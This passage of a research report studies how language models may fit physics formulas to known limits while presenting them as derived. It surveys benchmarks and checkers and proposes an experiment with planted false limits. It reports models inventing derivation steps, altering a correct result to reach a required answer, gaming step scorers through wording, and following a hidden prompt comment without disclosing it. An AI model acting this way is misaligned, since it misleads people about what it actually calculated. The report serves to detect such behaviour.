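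Developers could also reward the reasoning more directly. Mang and colleagues did this in mathematics using rubrics, which reduced the number of miracle steps. In physics, *Axiomatic World Modeling for Physics Reasoning* (2026) adds separate rewards for choosing the right governing law and for carrying out the steps consistently. An 8-billion-parameter model scored 24.2 on difficult problems when trained with the answer and step rewards, and 17.6 when trained with the answer and law rewards. These scores don't show whether the written derivations came to support the answers.

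### Stronger models

A better model derives more formulas correctly, which raises $p_D$ and weakens the incentive to reconstruct. In the example above, reconstruction no longer has an advantage once derivation passes 90% of the time. This fits the finding on QFT-Bench that unsupported answers become rarer as models improve.

A model could take much longer to unlearn this habit than to learn it. Suppose reconstruction has risen from 10% to 65% in four updates, and derivation then improves enough to pass 95% of the time. Derivation's pass rate is now only 0.05 higher than reconstruction's, so reconstruction would take 56 updates to return to 10%. Developers also tend to move on to harder problems as models improve, which lowers $p_D$ again.

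The puzzles of Helff and colleagues give mixed evidence. GPT-5 took only four shortcuts in 1,000 puzzles, while the much weaker GPT-5-nano took 368. But when the researchers let GPT-5-mini reason for longer, it solved more puzzles properly and also took more shortcuts, from none at the lowest setting to 32 at the middle one and over 80 at the highest. More reasoning seems to have helped it find both kinds of solution.

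### Why the text would claim a derivation

Rewarding a model for passing limit checks could teach it to choose formulas that fit the known limits and skip the calculation. The checks would not reward it for claiming to have derived the result, because a program that tests only the formula gives the same score whether the model says it guessed from the limits or writes a page of false algebra.

The claim to have derived the formula would need another cause. A model might write a derivation because the question asks for one, or because worked solutions in its training data usually contain one. Training could also reward the appearance of a derivation if the developer uses a second model to score the steps. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that trained a model against this kind of scorer. When the researchers rephrased the model's responses, 43% of its gain in reward vanished, so a large part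 of the gain had come from wording. If a developer combined such a scorer with limit checks, a fitted formula surrounded by convincing algebra could score well on both.

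## Tests that tell a derivation from a reconstruction

To find out whether a model relied on remembered limits, researchers have to change the problem and see whether the formula changes with it. Checking the original formula and the written steps shows only whether the formula is right and whether the steps justify it.

| Test | What the tester needs | If a reconstructed formula is wrong | If it is right |
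|---|---|---|---|
| Interior check | A value calculated from the premises, between the limits | It usually fails | It passes |
| Further term | The next coefficient of an expansion | It usually fails | It passes |
| Unnamed limit | A limiting case that the prompt leaves out | It may fail | It passes |
| Recomputed lines | The written steps and a computer algebra program | Some line doesn't follow | Some line doesn't follow |
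| Step rubric | A list of steps that a solution should contain | Steps are missing | Steps are missing |
| Premise audit | The written steps and an expert reader | A key claim has no support | A key claim has no support |
| Altered problem | A matched problem with one law or convention changed | The answer may keep the old limit | The answer may keep the old limit |

### Tests of the formula

An interior check needs a number that comes from the premises and not from anyone's formula. For the oscillator at $x=2$, adding the first five terms of each sum gives a mean energy of 0.313. The rival formulas, all of which have the right leading behaviour at both ends, differ from the exact values by these amounts:

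| Formula | Error at $x=2$ | Error at $x=4$ |
|---|---|---|
| $(1+x)e^{-x}$ | +30% | +23% |
| Family, $b=1$ | +15% | +13% |
| Family, $b=1/2$ | +8% | +6% |
| Family, $b=1/6$ | −3% | −7% |
| Family, $b=0.228$ | 0% | −3% |

The check can miss a wrong formula if the tolerance is too loose. At $x=2$, the formula with $b=1/6$ would pass under the 5% tolerance that Ran and colleagues used. A model with access to the test value could also tune its formula to match, which is how I chose $b=0.228$ for the last row. Testers should use several points and keep them hidden until the model has answered. They should also run the calculation themselves, since ChatGPT sometimes reported invented energies when Pozsgay and Vona let it make the comparison. If a reference formula exists, testers can use a computer algebra program to compare the whole expression with it, as Liu and colleagues did, but a new research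 problem has no reference formula.

Checking a further term of the expansion shows that the tuned formula is wrong. At small $x$, the formula's coefficient of $x^2$ is 0.114, while the exact one is $1/12$, or about 0.083. But this test adds nothing if the model already used that term to choose its formula, as with $b=1/6$.

Testing a limit that the prompt doesn't mention has a similar weakness. Consider two masses, $m_1$ and $m_2$, joined by a spring of stiffness $k$ on a frictionless track. If the second mass is very heavy, it acts as a wall, and the angular frequency of the vibration is $\sqrt{k/m_1}$. A model that reconstructed the formula from this limit alone might write $\sqrt{k/m_1}\,(1+m_1/m_2)$. When the first mass is very heavy instead, the frequency should approach $\sqrt{k/m_2}$, but this formula grows without bound. A model that used both limits could write $\sqrt{k/m_1}+\sqrt{k/m_2}$,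 which passes both checks but is 41% too high for equal masses.

The correct formula is $\sqrt{k/m_1+k/m_2}$. A model that guesses this formula because it fits both limits passes every test of this kind, since a correct formula has the right values, expansion terms and limits however the model found it. Failing a test doesn't show that the model reconstructed its formula either, because an algebra error can also produce a wrong value.

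### Recomputing each line

Computer algebra would have caught the jump in Opus 4.6's central charge, where one line implies $c=2$ and the next gives a formula that depends on $\lambda$. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) built an automatic checker of this kind in *Test-time Scaling Techniques in Theoretical Physics*. An AI agent split each solution into about eight steps and, for 83% of them, wrote a short program in SymPy, a computer algebra library, to repeat the calculation. In one cosmology problem, it found an integral that was wrong by a factor of $\sigma$, the width of a distribution.

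Gao and colleagues used the checker to choose among 50 attempts by Gemini 2.5 Pro at each of the 11 hardest problems in TPBench. The checker chose a correct answer for six problems, compared with four for taking the most common answer and three for the model's own grading. The maximum possible was seven, because none of the attempts at the other four problems was correct. On 14 easier problems, however, the most common answer was right 11 times and the checker's choice 10 times, so the evidence for the checker's advantage comes from very few problems.

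The checker also accepted wrong solutions. For 31% of the problems, several solutions with different answers scored equally well, though at most one answer could be right, so Gao and colleagues needed a tie-break. The checker could not verify tensor calculations in general relativity or path integrals in quantum field theory, and it could only partly verify approximations and limits. It sometimes marked down correct steps because it couldn't check them.

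A missing calculation is harder to catch than a wrong one. If a model goes from general remarks to "simplifying, we obtain", there may be no earlier expression for a computer algebra program to simplify. Even when there is one, the program may not finish simplifying it. *HELIOS* (2026) describes a system for planning spacecraft trajectories that uses SymPy to check a language model's equations. In complicated cases such as a solar sail, the simplification can take too long, and the system then accepts the equations unchecked.

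Splitting a problem into checkable parts can also make results worse. *Grading the Graders* (2026) reports on a system that solved 16, 15 and 13 of 20 mathematics problems in three runs, while the language model alone solved all 20 each time. The results depended mainly on how the model divided the problems. In one case, though, a check of the final answer caught an altered result that the step checks couldn't detect, so testing the last line separately is worthwhile.

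Mathematicians can write a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step. *Physics Supernova* (2025) points out that physics has no comparably reliable automatic check for derivations that start from a problem in ordinary language. Even if a program verifies all the algebra, someone still has to check that the first equation describes the physical situation.

### Scoring steps against a rubric

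A rubric can reveal a missing step because it lists what a solution should contain. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 compare correct and flawed solutions to about 16,000 mathematics problems and write a short list of steps to take for each problem, sometimes with mistakes to avoid and clever shortcuts to reward. A smaller model then judged whether a solution satisfied each item and which step the item concerned. For the oscillator, one item might be "sums the series $\sum n\,e^{-nx}$", which a solution that only fitted a formula to the limits would not satisfy.

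Xie and colleagues also used an AI judge to check the individual steps in 1,000 solutions by Qwen3-8B. Of the 388 solutions with correct answers, half contained at least one wrong step. Across these 388 solutions, 18.2% of the steps were wrong, and training that rewarded only the final answer would have reinforced them.

They then trained the model with separate rewards for each step. On the 30 problems of the 2025 AIME contest, 14 of its solutions (46.7%) had a correct answer and no wrong steps, compared with 10 (34.5%) after training with a single rubric score for the whole solution. The number of correct answers with a wrong step fell from two to zero, which is too small a change to show that training removed unsupported answers.

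The rubric judge agreed with human annotators on 89% of 664 items, and on 81% of the cases where both assigned an item to a step. Xie and colleagues did not test scientific reasoning, and they warn that rubrics written by one model may omit valid approaches. For example, a physicist could lose credit for finding the oscillator's energy by differentiating the logarithm of $\sum e^{-nx}$ without summing $\sum n\,e^{-nx}$. A model could also satisfy an item by writing down the expected intermediate result without calculating it. Rubric training in the Miracle Steps study reduced unsupported jumps but did not eliminate them.

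Physics benchmarks already use rubrics. For *PRL-BENCH*, Miao, Jin and colleagues (2026) turned 100 papers from *Physical Review Letters* into research tasks and used GPT-5 to score both the answers and the intermediate steps. The best of six models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 44 out of 100. Because the score combines answers and steps, it doesn't show how often a correct answer lacked support. But Claude Opus 4.6 often failed in a way that resembles reconstruction. It repeatedly attempted a derivation and added unsupported assumptions to keep it looking consistent. On the part of *PHYRD* where the answers are published results, GPT-5.6 Sol got 31 subquestions wrong. Graders classed 20 of these as incomplete or unsupported, a category that includes stating a result without the requested derivation.

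### Auditing for unstated premises

A derivation can consist of valid steps and still depend on an unjustified claim. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee (2026), in *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics*, looked for such claims in eight proofs that Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote for three questions from First Proof, a set of ten problems from mathematicians' own research. None of the proofs was correct, and in each a human reader found at least one essential claim without a proof or citation.

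One question in quantum field theory was whether a certain probability distribution and a shifted copy of it are equivalent, meaning that they assign zero probability to the same events. They are not. In one proof, Gemini asserted that the distribution was equivalent to a simpler one and added, "This is a fundamental result in constructive field theory." The assertion is false in three dimensions, but the rest of the proof follows from it correctly, so recomputing the later lines would not have exposed the problem.

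The citations were not the problem either. An automatic search matched 16 of the 22 citations to papers, although some matches were spurious, and the researchers confirmed no fabrications among the other six.

Banerjee and Bhattacharjee also built an automatic audit. A program searched for phrases such as "well-known", "standard argument" and "follows immediately", and a small language model judged whether each matching sentence made an essential claim without support. The model identified five such claims, and the human reader also considered all five unsupported. But they came from only four of the eight proofs.

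In the other four proofs, no phrase signaled the unsupported premise. Some applied a real theorem or established result where its conditions did not hold. One proof used a standard formula for integrals as if an extra factor made no difference, although the question was about the effect of that factor. Another expanded a power of a sum by ordinary algebra, which is invalid in that field theory without further corrections. The program would also have missed "simplifying, we obtain", because it contains none of the listed phrases.

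The study covered only eight proofs, all by a model that was not among the strongest, and only one person read them. Because every proof contained an unsupported claim, the study provides little evidence of how often the automatic audit would wrongly flag sound work. Physicists also quote standard results routinely, so an auditor has to decide whether a quoted result is a reasonable starting point or already contains the answer.

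### Changing a law or convention

If a model calculates its answer, changing the premises should change the answer accordingly. Suppose the oscillator can hold at most two lumps of energy. At high temperature it is equally likely to hold zero, one or two, so its mean energy is one lump. In units of $kT$ this is $x$, which goes to zero as the temperature rises, while the ordinary oscillator's energy approaches 1. If the model's answer still approaches 1, that suggests it used the remembered limit or the whole remembered formula.

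*PHYRD* has 43 problems that change a condition in a published paper, so the paper's formulas may no longer apply. Without tools, five models fully solved between 19% and 74% of them. Calculation errors fell from 123 to 67 with access to computation and search, but conceptual errors stayed about the same, at 70 without tools and 75 with them. Software can do a model's algebra and still leave it using a relation that no longer holds. But the runs with tools had different reasoning budgets, so the tools may not explain the whole difference.

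*Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (Zhang, 2026) replaces the laws of physics with those of three parallel worlds. In the first, force is proportional to velocity instead of acceleration ($F=mv$). The second follows Aristotle's mechanics, in which heavy things fall faster. In the third, Decay World, every measurable quantity loses 1% of its value each second.

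Zhang tested Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with five trials per model in each world. The models received 10 to 12 observations in everyday language and had to find the laws without using standard physics terms. They then rewrote the laws in usable form, predicted outcomes in new situations and reviewed their own work. Each stage took place in a new session, where the model saw only its final responses from earlier stages. Two AI judges scored the results, and a human audit settled their disagreements.

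Models passed 6 of 15 trials in the $F=mv$ world, 6 of 15 in Aristotle's world and none of 15 in Decay World. In the $F=mv$ world, Gemini reintroduced Newton's law in four of its five trials. But none of the 45 numerical predictions in that world had the right direction of change but a ratio from standard physics.

In Decay World, 23 of 60 numerical predictions had the right direction but the wrong ratio, and none had the wrong direction. Zhang attributes the wrong ratios to models using standard physics, most often by assuming that energy decays by 1% a second and working back to the measured quantity. For example, a spring's energy is proportional to the square of its amplitude. If the amplitude starts at 10 cm and loses 1% a second, it falls to 3.7 cm after 100 seconds, but if the energy loses 1% a second, the amplitude falls only to about 6 cm. A test of direction alone would have accepted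 both answers.

This is evidence that remembered physics can displace a stated or inferred rule, but not that models fit formulas to limits. The remembered relations connected energy to other quantities. Each prediction also depended on laws the model had written earlier, so some wrong ratios may have come from a poorly inferred law. The judges were unreliable too. When they disagreed, the human audit supported the Claude judge in 3 of 17 cases for the Aristotelian world and 10 of 12 for the $F=mv$ world.

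A model may fail a changed problem because the new version is harder, so researchers also need a comparable change that leaves the remembered formula valid, as Ran and colleagues had. A model that adjusts its answer to the change may still not have derived that answer, because it could work out the new limits and guess a formula that connects them.

### Cross-checks and honesty instructions

Asking several models for the same formula is an easy check, but they may share a mistake, as Schwartz found when three models missed the same terms. Models that have learned the same limits could also join them in the same way. Agreement can mislead even within one model. In the TPBench results, Gemini's most common answer over 50 attempts was wrong for three of the 11 hardest problems, even though at least one attempt at each was correct.

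A reviewer should therefore do some independent work. *Can Theoretical Physics Research Benefit from Language Agents?* recommends hiding the intermediate work from AI critics. *Solver Agent* (2026) describes a system for theoretical physics whose reviewers have separate instructions and tools, so they can recalculate important quantities. It also notes that a review can miss a defect just as the original derivation did. A second model can best help detect a reconstruction by calculating the quantity from the premises at a point between the known limits, without seeing the proposed formula.

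Asking a model to review its own work is a much weaker test. In the parallel-world trials with an error in the first three stages, the model's review reported no earlier error in 5 of 6, 7 of 9 and 10 of 15 cases.

Schwartz's instruction to show the calculation or say "I don't know" gives a model an acceptable alternative to guessing, but no study found so far has measured how it affects physics derivations. Yang and Wang's results suggest a drawback, since offering a "flawed" option made some models solve fewer valid problems. Asking for steps can also lead a model to invent them. In *Many Paths to the Same Mistake* (2026), researchers gave a model a wrong answer and asked for reasoning that led to it. In one case the model correctly derived 18, then changed the calculation without justification to reach the required 36. Asking a model to mark each formula as calculated, quoted or guessed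 may be more useful, because a reader can then check each label.

### A proposed experiment

This report proposes the following design to test whether a limit determines which formula a model writes, and whether the model presents that formula as derived.

The experiment needs problems with a known answer that the model is unlikely to remember. Researchers could invent them and discard any that the model answers correctly without reasoning. The problems should be hard enough for derivations to fail often. The oscillator with at most two lumps is too easy for current models, but it illustrates the method. Let $N$ be the mean number of lumps. At low temperature $N$ approaches $e^{-x}$, and at high temperature it approaches 1. The model would receive one of four prompts:

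- the premises alone;
- the premises and both true limits;
- the premises, the true low-temperature limit and a false high-temperature limit of $3/2$;
- premises that allow three lumps, with a high-temperature limit of $3/2$, which is then true.

Before the experiment, researchers would give the limits without the premises to the model and to physicists, and record the formulas they propose. These would serve as the plausible interpolations. For the example, the candidates might include the following, all of which approach $e^{-x}$ at low temperature:

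| Formula for $N$ | High-temperature limit | Value at $x=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| Exact, at most two lumps | 1 | 0.680 |
| $e^{-x}$ | 1 | 0.607 |
| $e^{-x}(1+\tfrac12 e^{-x})$ | 3/2 | 0.790 |
| $1/(e^x-\tfrac13)$ | 3/2 | 0.760 |
| Exact, at most three lumps | 3/2 | 0.915 |

A model that calculates from the premises should give 0.680 despite the false limit, and 0.915 when the premises allow three lumps. If the model writes formulas such as the third and fourth in the table when given the false limit, but rarely does without it, the limit is influencing its choice. The prompt with true limits is also useful because the model could answer $e^{-x}$, which fits every limit it was given but is wrong between them.

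Two physicists who don't know which prompt the model received would then read each response. They would record whether the steps yield the formula and whether the response presents the formula as derived, acknowledges using a limit or points out the contradiction. They would also look for a correct calculation followed by an unexplained change. A response would show the full behaviour if its formula followed the false limit, its steps didn't produce that formula and it presented the formula as derived.

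A statement planted in the prompt can change a model's answer to a physics question without appearing in its explanation. In an example from *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, a model was asked how the Sun's pull on Mars would change if the Sun were twice as massive. A comment in the prompt marked the wrong answer, "four times as much", as correct. The model chose that answer and did not mention the comment.

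Such an answer could come from following the prompt rather than from reconstruction. The instructions should therefore say that the premises are reliable but other remarks may be wrong. Researchers could also vary the source of the false limit, attributing it to a colleague, a textbook or nobody. *Lie to Me* similarly uses six kinds of hint that point to the same wrong answer, so that differences between the results come from the kind of hint.

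If the false limit appeared in 5% of answers without the planted statement and 20% with it, about 75 problems per prompt would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Repeated attempts at one problem would not count as separate problems, because they tend to share the same errors.

The experiment would show how models use limits given in the prompt, but they might use remembered limits differently. To test this, researchers could add problems in which an altered law makes a textbook limit false, and leave all limits out of the prompt. They should also include open models whose full reasoning they can read, since a proprietary model may do the missing calculation in hidden reasoning.
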